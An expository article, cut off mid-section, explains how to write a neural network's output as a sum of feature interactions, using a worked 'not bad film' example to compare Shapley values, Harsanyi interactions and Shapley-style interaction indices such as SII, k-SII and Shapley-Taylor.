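# Explaining a Neural Network's Output as a Sum of Feature Interactions, and Estimating Their Weights

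## From a trained network to a score for every subset of features

Feature-interaction explanations are methods for explaining why a trained neural network produced a particular output on a particular input. They mask parts of the input, run the network again and record how the output changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals. They then use these records to write the original output as a sum of terms. Each term belongs either to a single part of the input, such as one word of a sentence, or to a group of two or more parts, in which case it measures an effect that the parts have only in combination.

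The interaction methods extend feature attribution, an older and simpler kind of explanation that gives each part of the input one number for its share in the output. The best-known example is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). A SHAP explanation is additive, meaning that a base value plus the numbers for all parts of the input equals the network's output. It is also local, meaning that it concerns one prediction on one input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The interaction methods are also local, so the word "bad" gets a different set of numbers in each review.

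### One score per word

A single number for each word can't show that one word's effect depends on another. Suppose a network rates film reviews as positive or negative, and one review contains the words "not bad". Giving "bad" a negative number fits the word's usual effect, but in this review the word is part of a compliment. Giving it a positive number fits this review, but suggests that the network treats "bad" as praise even without "not".

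Networks differ on this point. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) compared two of them on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that they had tuned on movie reviews, predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence. A simpler convolutional network, trained from scratch, predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. They then used each network's second derivatives, rather than masking, to compute a number for every pair of words. In DistilBERT, the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive number, although "bad" alone was negative. In the convolutional network, most of the interactions they found were negative, including "movie not" and "movie bad". DistilBERT was also more accurate on held-out reviews, at about 91% against 82%. One sentence can't establish that negation accounts for that gap, but the pair numbers suggest a specific hypothesis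 for a developer to test, which a list of word scores would not.

A double negative causes a similar problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". The positive score for "never" has a basis, since masking the word turns the prediction from positive to negative, but it doesn't show that the two words work as a unit.

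Researchers were measuring interactions before the current methods existed. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, studied an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time. They collected short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", took the score of each whole phrase, and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated. The remainder clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative. Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argued that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing.

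### Building the set function

To measure what a group of words does together, we need the network's output when only some of the words are present. The set function v(S) gives this output for every subset S of the words. Building it takes a few decisions and many runs of the network.

The first step is to divide the input into n features, which are the parts one chooses to mask or leave in place as units. N is the set of all n features. In a table of data, the natural features are the columns. In text, they may be words, phrases, sentences or entire documents. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, used 10 words or phrases per prompt for language models, 10 patches per picture for image classifiers, and nine parts of a motorbike (such as the seat, handle and front wheel) for a network that classifies three-dimensional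 point clouds.

Next comes the choice of a single number to explain. A classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, per class, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A language model does the same with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One option is to explain the logit of the class of interest. Another, which Zhang and colleagues use in all their experiments, is the log odds of the correct class or of the next token:

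$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to that class or token. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log odds of 3 about 95%, and log odds of −4 about 2%. A probability of 95% can rise by at most five more points, while log odds can grow without limit, which makes them more convenient for a sum of contributions. The log odds of a class equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so unlike the logit itself, they fall when another class's logit rises and the class's own logit stays the same. For a longer generated answer, Kang and colleagues take the network's answer to the full input and measure the probability that the network assigns to that same text when parts of the input are missing.

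The next step is to remove the features outside the chosen subset S. Most networks can't accept an input with missing features, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so each one is replaced with a baseline value. The result is called a masked input. For numerical features, common baselines are zero and the average over many inputs, according to Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*. In text, a language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding. To mask a word, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, replace its embeddings with a fixed vector meant to represent a "no-information state". For the motorbikes, Zhang and colleagues moved all the points of a masked part to the centre of the cloud. No baseline is perfectly neutral, and changing the baseline can change every number computed afterwards.

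In their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into a 5-by-5 grid of blocks and chose the 10 blocks with the largest average activation as features. They never masked the other 15 blocks. Even with all 10 features masked, the network still had most of the picture, so v(∅), its output for the empty subset, was specific to that picture. In general, v(∅) need not be zero. The output changes by v(N) − v(∅) between masking all the features and masking none, and an explanation divides this change among the features.

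To score a subset S, we keep the features in S as they are, replace the rest with their baseline values, and run the network. The output is v(S). We repeat this for every subset. (Kang and colleagues instead use S for the features they mask, so their f(S) is v(N∖S) in the more common notation.) Covert and colleagues found 26 existing explanation methods that depend on removing features in some similar way. They trace the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an outcome by comparing a case where some circumstance is present with an otherwise similar case where it is absent.

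Each feature is either masked or not, so n features give 2ⁿ masked inputs. Ten features give 1,024 inputs, which are easy to run. Twenty give 1,048,576, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call running every masked input generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Zhang and colleagues would have needed more than 33 million runs per image to cover all 25 blocks of their grid, so they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 features, which needed only 8,192 runs.

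### Eight scores for three words

As an invented example, suppose a sentiment network receives a review consisting of the words "not", "bad" and "film", and let v be the log odds that the review is positive. In the arguments of v, n, b and f stand for the three words.

| Words left unmasked | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | v(∅) = 0 | 50% |
| not | v(n) = −1 | 27% |
| bad | v(b) = −3 | 5% |
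| film | v(f) = 0 | 50% |
| not, bad | v(nb) = 2 | 88% |
| not, film | v(nf) = −1 | 27% |
| bad, film | v(bf) = −4 | 2% |
| not, bad, film | v(nbf) = 3 | 95% |

With every word masked, the score is a neutral 0. "Not" alone lowers it by 1, and "bad" alone lowers it by 3. If these effects added up, the pair would score −4. It actually scores 2, and the difference of 6 can't be attributed to either word alone. "Film" has no effect alone, but it moves the score further from zero when added to "bad" (from −3 to −4) or "not bad" (from 2 to 3).

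### The Shapley value

Scores for every subset are also standard in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve by working together. Players take the place of features, a subset of players is a coalition, and v(S) is what coalition S can earn. The players must then divide the earnings of the full group. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing them in 1953, and it has become a central concept of the field (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008).

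The rule rests on the marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S, which is the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The difficulty is that this amount usually depends on who is already in the coalition, a point that Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, make when they introduce the rule. Shapley's answer was to average. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, note what each one adds on arrival, and take the mean over all possible orders. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula:

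$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to order those who come earlier and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those who come later, out of n! orders.

Three words can be added in six orders, few enough to list in full. Each row below shows how much each word changes the score when it is added.

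| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "bad" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| not, film, bad | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| bad, film, not | 7 | −3 | −1 |
| film, not, bad | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | 7 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.67** | **0.17** | **0.17** |

The averages are 16/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which sum to 3, or v(N) − v(∅). The averages sum to v(N) − v(∅) for any set function, because the additions in each row lead from v(∅) to v(N). This property is called efficiency. The Shapley value has three more properties that seem fair. Two features that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same value, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and when two set functions are added, their values add too. Shapley proved that no other rule for assigning one number to each player has all four properties.

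"Bad" gets 0.17, which looks close to neutral, yet adding "bad" to any masked input moves the score by at least 3. It adds 3 or 4 in the three orders where "not" comes first and subtracts 3 or 4 in the other three, so the changes nearly cancel in the average. "Film" also gets 0.17, though it never moves the score by more than 1. The rule therefore gives the same value to the second most important word in the review and to one that hardly matters. "Not" looks strongly positive, even though it lowers the score on its own.

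The arithmetic is correct, and so is Shapley's theorem, which identifies the best rule, by those four standards, for giving each feature one number. But the theorem doesn't establish whether one number per feature is enough. Apart from v(∅), the set function in the example contains seven numbers, which the Shapley values reduce to three. With ten features, they reduce 1,023 numbers to ten. Many different set functions must therefore share the same Shapley values. For example, a second network might always add 2.67 for "not", 0.17 for "bad" and 0.17 for "film", whatever else is present. It would have the same Shapley values as the first network, but it would give the review "bad film" a slightly positive score of 0.33, where the first network gives −4.

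The cancellation can be complete. Janizek and colleagues discuss a network with two on-off inputs whose output is high when exactly one of them is on and low otherwise. Suppose the high output is 1, the low output is 0, and the baseline is both inputs off. When both inputs are on, each one adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, so both Shapley values are zero. A network that ignored its inputs would have the same Shapley values. To tell the two networks apart, an explanation needs a separate number for the pair, and Harsanyi interactions provide one for every subset of features.

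## The exact decomposition into Harsanyi interactions

The Harsanyi interaction of a group of features is the part of the network's output that the group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. To compute these interactions, we start from the fully masked input and work upwards. The empty set gets the output with everything masked, so I(∅) = v(∅). A single feature gets the change in the output when we unmask that feature alone. For a larger subset S, we take the output v(S) and subtract the interactions of all the smaller subsets inside S:

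$$I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} I(T)$$

The sum runs over every subset T of S except S itself. For the invented review "not bad film", the eight scores give eight interaction weights.

| Subset | Score minus smaller interactions | Interaction weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | I(∅) = 0 |
| not | −1 − 0 | I(n) = −1 |
| bad | −3 − 0 | I(b) = −3 |
| film | 0 − 0 | I(f) = 0 |
| not, bad | 2 − (−1 − 3) | I(nb) = 6 |
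| not, film | −1 − (−1 + 0) | I(nf) = 0 |
| bad, film | −4 − (−3 + 0) | I(bf) = −1 |
| not, bad, film | 3 − (−1 − 3 + 0 + 6 + 0 − 1) | I(nbf) = 2 |

The weight of 6 for "not" and "bad" together is the difference we couldn't attribute to either word alone. "Film" has a weight of 0 by itself, −1 combined with "bad", and 2 combined with both other words. All the weights add up to 3, the score of the full review.

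Chen and colleagues use the same recursion but first subtract v(∅) from every output. This makes I(∅) zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

### Why the weights reproduce every output

Substituting the recursion into itself gives a formula that uses only the outputs. For a pair, it is I(nb) = v(nb) − v(n) − v(b) + v(∅). For three features, we add the output for the full set, subtract the outputs for the three pairs, add those for the three single features and subtract v(∅). In the example that makes 3 − 2 + 1 + 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 2, as before. In general, the signs alternate with the size of the subset:

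$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

To recover an output from the weights, we add up the interactions of all the subsets that are still unmasked:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

To see why this works, we replace each I(T) on the right with its alternating sum. Each output v(L) then occurs once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S. Its sign is plus if T has an even number of features more than L, and minus if the number is odd. If L is smaller than S, some feature i belongs to S but not to L, and the sets T form pairs that differ only in whether they include i. The two sets in a pair give v(L) opposite signs, so all its occurrences cancel. If L equals S, the only possible T is S itself, so v(S) occurs once, with a plus sign, and is all that remains.

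*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that this identity holds for a network's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and that no other weights satisfy it. Suppose another set of weights w also reproduces every output. On the fully masked input, the only term is w(∅), so it must equal v(∅). With only feature i unmasked, the total is w(∅) + w(i), so w(i) must equal v(i) − v(∅). We can continue through the pairs, the triples and so on. Each equation for v(S) has only one unknown, w(S), because the earlier steps have already determined the weights of all the smaller subsets.

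The decomposition predates its use on neural networks. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces it to Shapley's 1953 paper, which showed that every cooperative game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of "unanimity games". The unanimity game of a group T assigns 1 to any coalition that includes all of T, and 0 to any other. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, interpreted the weights as dividends, an idea he had introduced in 1959. Each coalition pays its members a dividend, which may be negative, and a coalition's earnings equal its own dividend plus those of all the coalitions inside it.

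In combinatorics, computing the weights from the outputs is called a Möbius transform, and summing the weights inverts it. Faigle and Grabisch (2014) give "Möbius inverse" as another term for the dividends themselves.

### Reading a weight as an AND

The uniqueness proof relies on a particular rule for when a term counts, namely that all of its features must be unmasked. We can write the rule as a product. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. The product of the x's in a subset is then 1 if all of its features are present, and 0 if even one is missing. For the review, the whole table of scores becomes a short polynomial:

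$$v = -x_n - 3x_b + 6x_n x_b - x_b x_f + 2x_n x_b x_f$$

If we mask "not", three of the five terms disappear. The other two add up to −3 − 1 = −4, the correct score for "bad film". The Shapley values alone added up to 0.33 for the same phrase.

Ren, Li and colleagues draw the same polynomial as a three-layer graph. The bottom layer has a node for each feature, and the middle layer has a node for each subset, which switches on only if all the features in the subset are present. The top node adds up the weights of the middle nodes that are on. Their example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the joint effect. They call the middle nodes causal patterns, but add that the causality is only between the network's input and output and need not match any causal relation in the world. Because the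 explanation is local, a group of image patches that covers a cat's head in one picture may have a large weight there and a weight near zero in a picture of a bus.

The weight of 6 for "not" and "bad" is their joint effect when all the other words are masked. The score of the phrase "not bad" is only 2, because it also includes the weights of the two single words. The joint effect can change when other words are present. If we leave "film" unmasked throughout and repeat the calculation, we get v(nbf) − v(nf) − v(bf) + v(f) = 3 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 8. The difference between 8 and 6 is the three-word weight, I(nbf) = 2, which measures how much stronger the interaction between "not" and "bad" becomes when "film" is present.

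The same relation holds for subsets of any size. The weight of S with one more feature i is the weight of S computed with i unmasked, minus the weight of S computed with i masked. This lets us compute all the weights quickly from the table of outputs. We go through the features in turn, and for each one we take every entry whose subset includes the feature and subtract the entry for the same subset without it. After the last feature, the table contains the weights. For ten features this takes 5,120 subtractions, which is trivial compared with running the network 1,024 times.

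### Equal shares and the Shapley value

The Shapley value has a simple relation to these weights. Suppose that we unmask the words one at a time in a random order. The score at any moment is the sum of the weights of all subsets whose members are already present. The weight I(S) therefore enters the score when the last member of S arrives, and it counts as part of that member's contribution. Each member of S is equally likely to be the last to arrive, so on average each gets an equal share:

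$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Dehez notes that Shapley derived the better-known formula, with its factorials, from this one. For the review, the shares are as follows.

| Interaction | Weight | Share of "not" | Share of "bad" | Share of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | | |
| bad | −3 | | −3 | |
| film | 0 | | | 0 |
| not, bad | 6 | 3 | 3 | |
| not, film | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
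| bad, film | −1 | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| not, bad, film | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2.67** | **0.17** | **0.17** |

The totals match the averages over the six orders of arrival. The table also shows why "bad" and "film" have the same value. "Bad" has an effect of −3 on its own, which its half of the interaction with "not" cancels exactly. "Film" has no effect on its own, so both words are left with −0.5 from one small interaction and 0.67 from another. In the network whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, each input has a weight of 1 and the pair has a weight of −2, so each input's Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0.

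Dehez also describes weighted Shapley values, which divide each dividend in proportion to fixed weights for the players instead of equally. If "not" had twice the weight of "bad", it would receive 4 of the 6 points and "bad" would receive 2. A larger weight doesn't always help a player, because it also brings a larger share of any negative dividend.

Chen and colleagues used the equal-shares formula to design HarsanyiNet, a network that gives its exact Shapley values in a single run. Each hidden unit depends on a particular set of features and outputs zero if any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among its features gives the Shapley values. This method depends on the architecture, so it doesn't help to explain an existing ordinary network.

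### The axioms

The Harsanyi interactions share several properties with the Shapley value. They are efficient, meaning that all of them except I(∅) add up to v(N) − v(∅). They are also linear, so if we add the outputs of two networks, the weights for the sum are the sums of the two networks' weights. This makes it easy to compare classes, because the weights for the difference between two logits are the differences between the weights for each logit. If two features are interchangeable, combining either one with the same group of other features gives the same weight. Renaming the features changes only the labels on the weights.

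Ren, Li and colleagues prove these properties and three others. The first is the recursive relation that we used to compare 8 with 6. The second is that a feature which always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, has no interactions with other features. The third is that if the output equals some number c when all the features in T are present and 0 otherwise, then I(T) = c and every other weight is zero. This third property and linearity together determine all the weights, since every set function is a sum of such functions.

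The interactions are better than Shapley values at identifying features that a network ignores. A feature's Shapley value can be zero because its effects cancel, but the interactions involving it are all zero if and only if it never contributes anything. Dehez notes this result for players and their dividends, which correspond to features and their interactions here.

### Taylor terms and fourteen attribution methods

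The same weights come out of a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the network's output around the baseline values b₁, …, bₙ. Apart from the constant f(b), each term in the expansion is a number multiplied by powers of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ. One of their examples, for a face-recognition network, is

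$$c\,(x_{\text{eye}} - b_{\text{eye}})^2\,(x_{\text{nose}} - b_{\text{nose}})\,(x_{\text{mouth}} - b_{\text{mouth}})$$

Masking the nose sets x_nose equal to b_nose. The nose's factor then becomes zero, so the whole term disappears even though the eye and the mouth are still present. Every Taylor term is therefore an AND over the features in it.

For each set S, we add up all the terms that involve exactly the features in S, whatever their powers. These sums reproduce the output on every masked input, because masking a feature removes the terms that contain it and leaves the rest unchanged. Only one set of weights can do this, so the sums must be the Harsanyi interactions, as Deng and colleagues also prove.

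The argument requires a smooth function, but many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero. Deng and colleagues instead use softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU. The alternating sum uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require this change.

The expansion makes it possible to compare methods that give one number per feature, because each method amounts to a rule for dividing the terms among the features. Deng and colleagues work through fourteen of them. Their introductory example is a network that recognises study rooms, with the output

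$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

where each x is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects in the room, f is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the interaction, or 3.67, and gives the desk and the lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion-1, a method that masks one feature at a time and records how far the output falls, gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp. These numbers add up to 9, because the method counts the interaction in full for each of the three objects. A variant for images, Occlusion-patch, masks a whole patch and assigns the fall in output to every pixel in it. A pixel may then get credit for an interaction in which only its neighbours take part.

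Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input, divides each Taylor term among its variables in proportion to their powers. It assigns two thirds of a term such as x²y to x and one third to y, while the Shapley value assigns half to each.

Deng and colleagues propose that a method should assign a feature's independent effect entirely to that feature and divide an interaction only among its members, with no part left out or counted twice. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet these requirements, but Occlusion-1 doesn't. The requirements help catch double counting, but they don't determine how to divide an interaction, since two methods can meet all of them and still divide x²y differently.

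Deng and colleagues' account of the fourteen methods is also less informative about some of the simpler ones. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at the original input. They describe it as keeping a single first-order term for each feature and no interactions. This is true of the linear model that the method substitutes for the network, but not of the network itself. In the study-room function, the slope for the book with all the objects present is 3 + 2 = 5, which already includes the interaction.

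### Where the decomposition strains

The exact decomposition turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ weights, so the list of weights is as long as the table of outputs. It helps a reader only if most of the weights are close enough to zero to ignore, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

Small irregularities in the outputs can also cause large ones in the weights. Suppose each output has an independent random error with the same variance. I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, and the variances add up whatever the signs, so the error in I(S) has 2^|S| times the variance of the error in a single output. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why a network may fail to have a small number of important interactions. If the error in each output has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the weight of a single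 feature has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the error in the weight of ten features together has one of about 3.2. The second figure is larger than the entire score of the "not bad film" review. The same errors mostly average out in the Shapley value of one of the ten features, where their standard deviation is only about 0.02.

A trained network normally returns the same output each time it receives the same masked input, so these errors needn't be random in the everyday sense. Small, erratic differences between the outputs for similar masked inputs have the same effect as random errors. The weights still reproduce every output exactly, because their errors cancel when we add them up, but a single high-order weight may be mostly noise.

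Simple rules can also need many terms if they aren't ANDs. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", either word alone lowers the score by 3, and the second makes no further difference. Each single weight is −3, and the pair has a weight of +3. This positive weight corrects for counting the same complaint twice, and doesn't mean that the network treats "awful, terrible" as praise. But "not" and "bad" also combine two negative single weights with a positive pair weight. To tell repetition from negation, one has to add the terms and check whether the total is still negative.

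With more features, the corrections need corrections of their own. If the output changes by c as soon as at least one of m features is present, every non-empty subset of those features has a weight of c or −c:

$$I(S) = (-1)^{|S|+1}\,c$$

A single OR over m inputs thus becomes 2^m − 1 AND terms, whose signs alternate as the order rises. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises sky if any one of several patches is blue. With ten patches, this rule would produce 1,023 terms of equal magnitude. They suggest treating such a rule as a single concept and removing it before computing the remaining terms. Later methods do something similar by allowing OR terms alongside the AND terms.

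An output that is +1 when the number of unmasked features is odd and −1 when it is even is worse still. Every weight has magnitude 2^|S|, so with ten features the highest-order weight is −1,024, although the output stays between −1 and 1. Ren, Gao and colleagues consider parity untypical of classification. That seems right for photographs and film reviews, but a network may well have to learn parity for a task such as checking binary codes.

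Ren, Li and colleagues write that exact matching on all masked inputs "guarantees that the causal graph encodes the same logic" as the network. The identity can't support that claim by itself, because it holds for every set function. If we replaced the review's eight scores with dice rolls, the same formula would still give eight weights that reproduce every score exactly.

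## Shapley-style interaction indices of limited order

Not counting the constant I(∅), ten features have 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, which is too many to read. An explanation that stops at pairs has only 55 weights, ten for the single features and 45 for the pairs. We write ℓ for the highest order an explanation includes, so here ℓ = 2.

If we compute the exact decomposition and delete everything above order ℓ, the remaining weights no longer add up to the output. For "not bad film", deleting the three-word weight of 2 leaves a total of 1, which lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 73%. We therefore have to distribute the effects of the larger subsets among the smaller ones, and an interaction index is a rule for doing so. For ℓ = 1, the Shapley value is such a rule, and it divides each interaction equally among its features. For higher ℓ there are many competing rules. *shapiq*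 (2024), a software library for such explanations, computes 18 interaction indices and related quantities from game theory.

### The discrete derivative

Most of these rules start from the same measurement. Take a group of features S and a set T of other features that we leave unmasked throughout. The discrete derivative of S at T is the joint effect of the group in that context:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

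For a single feature, this is the marginal contribution v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). For a pair, it is v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), which is positive if unmasking i increases the contribution of j. For "not" and "bad", it is 6 with "film" masked and 8 with "film" unmasked, as we found above. For "bad" and "film", it is −1 with "not" masked and 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1 with "not" unmasked, so even the sign depends on the context.

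With every other feature masked, the discrete derivative is the Harsanyi interaction I(S). In any other context it also includes the interactions between S and the unmasked features:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} I(S \cup L)$$

An index can therefore average the derivative over many contexts T, and each way of averaging is also a rule for redistributing Harsanyi interactions. The derivative includes I(S ∪ L) only in contexts where all of L is unmasked, so S receives a share of I(S ∪ L) equal to the probability that all of L is unmasked.

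### Why the Shapley axioms leave a choice

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) extended the Shapley value's linearity, symmetry and dummy properties from single features to groups. The extended dummy property gives a weight of zero to every group containing a feature that never changes the output. Efficiency also extends naturally, by requiring the weights of all single features and groups up to order ℓ to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

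For single features, these four properties leave only one rule. By linearity, we can treat each Harsanyi interaction separately. Suppose the output is 1 if three particular features are all unmasked, and 0 otherwise. Every other feature gets zero because it is a dummy. The three features are interchangeable, so they get equal weights, and by efficiency each weight is 1/3. The same steps work for an AND of any number of features.

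At ℓ = 2, the same AND has three single weights, all equal to a, and three pair weights, all equal to b. Efficiency requires that 3a + 3b = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns. Setting a = 1/3 and b = 0 gives the Shapley values again and leaves the pairs unused. The Shapley-Taylor index sets a = 0 and b = 1/3, while Faith-Shap sets a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. Both have all four properties, so we need a further requirement to choose between them.

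### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The oldest of the indices compared here keep the Shapley value for single features and extend it upwards. To compute the Shapley interaction index (SII) of a group S, we glue its members together into one player, let all the players arrive in random order, and take the discrete derivative of S at the set of features that arrived earlier. The average over all orders is

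$$\text{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

The second form follows because the glued player arrives after m given other features with probability 1/(m + 1). For "not" and "bad", the index is 6 + 2/2 = 7.

A recursive axiom singles out this index. For a pair, it requires the index to equal one feature's Shapley value when the other is always unmasked, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. With "bad" unmasked, "not" adds 5 or 7 depending on "film", so its Shapley value is 6. With "bad" masked, its Shapley value is −1, so the difference is again 7. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent version in which the two words become one player. The merged player "not bad" has a Shapley value of 2.5. Subtracting the Shapley values of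 "not" without "bad" (−1) and "bad" without "not" (−3.5) also gives 7.

However, SII does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that the weights add up to the change in output. The single-feature weights are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change, and any pair weights are added to that sum. For the review, the SII weights up to order two add up to 11, while the output changes by only 3.

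The Banzhaf interaction index has the same recursive structure but starts from the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of weighted voting. It gives every context the same weight, as if we tossed a fair coin for each of the other features to decide whether to mask it:

$$\text{BII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\,\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|T|-|S|} I(T)$$

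In the review, "not" has a Banzhaf value of 2.5, while "bad" and "film" both have zero. These add up to 2.5 rather than 3, so even the single weights aren't efficient. But when we merge two features, the Banzhaf value of the merged feature equals the sum of their separate values. If we treat "not bad" as one feature, its Banzhaf value is 2.5, the same as the sum for the two words. Its Shapley value is also 2.5, but the Shapley values of the separate words add up to 2.83. The Banzhaf value's additivity is useful when it isn't obvious whether to mask words or phrases.

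### k-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restored efficiency with k-Shapley values, or k-SII, where k is the maximum order that we call ℓ. At ℓ = 2, each pair keeps its SII, and each single feature gives back half the SII of every pair it belongs to:

$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{SII}(\{i,j\})$$

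Each pair has two members, so the amount they give back is exactly the amount that the pair adds. For "not", this makes 2.67 − ½(7 + 1) = −1.33. At higher orders, the correction uses the Bernoulli numbers B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on, which are the only coefficients that make the total come out right:

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| \le \ell - |S|}} B_{|K|}\; \text{SII}(S \cup K)$$

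In terms of Harsanyi interactions, a subset S of a larger set T receives the fraction

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-|S|} \binom{|T|-|S|}{k}\frac{B_k}{|T|-|S|-k+1}$$

of I(T). If T has at most ℓ features, this fraction is zero for every S smaller than T and one for T itself, so the small interactions stay where they were. With ℓ = n, k-SII therefore gives the full Harsanyi decomposition, and with ℓ = 1 it gives the Shapley values.

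Fumagalli and colleagues show how each added order changes the explanation's prediction for a masked input. To go from order one to order two, we subtract half the SII of each pair in which one feature is masked and the other is not. When "not" is masked, leaving "bad film", the Shapley values alone predict a score of 0.33. The SII is 7 for "not" and "bad" and 1 for "not" and "film", so the new prediction is 0.33 − (7 + 1)/2 = −3.67, close to the true score of −4.

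### The Shapley-Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* replaces the recursive axiom with an "interaction distribution" axiom. If the output is a single AND over the features in T, then any smaller group inside T must get zero unless it has exactly ℓ features. Every group below order ℓ therefore keeps its own Harsanyi interaction and nothing else. By symmetry and efficiency, the groups of order ℓ inside T divide each larger interaction equally:

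$$\text{STI}(S) = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| < \ell \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{\binom{|T|}{\ell}} & \text{if } |S| = \ell \end{cases}$$

We can also compute this index by letting features arrive in random order. We credit each subset's interaction jointly to the last ℓ of its members to arrive, whereas for the Shapley value we credit it to the last member alone. The name comes from the Taylor series with a remainder, in which the terms below order ℓ are derivatives at the starting point (the fully masked input) and the remainder contains everything else.

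### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that both the recursive axiom and the interaction distribution axiom are less natural than Shapley's original four. They use a different property of the Shapley values, which is that they are the additive explanation that best predicts the outputs for masked inputs, if we weight the errors in a particular way. Faith-Shap is the best explanation of order ℓ under the same weighting, with exact predictions required when all the features are masked and when none are. (The weighting is the Shapley kernel, and the fit is a least-squares regression.) Tsai and colleagues prove that among indices defined as a best fit of this kind, only Faith-Shap has all four properties. Its redistribution rule is the most complicated one here:

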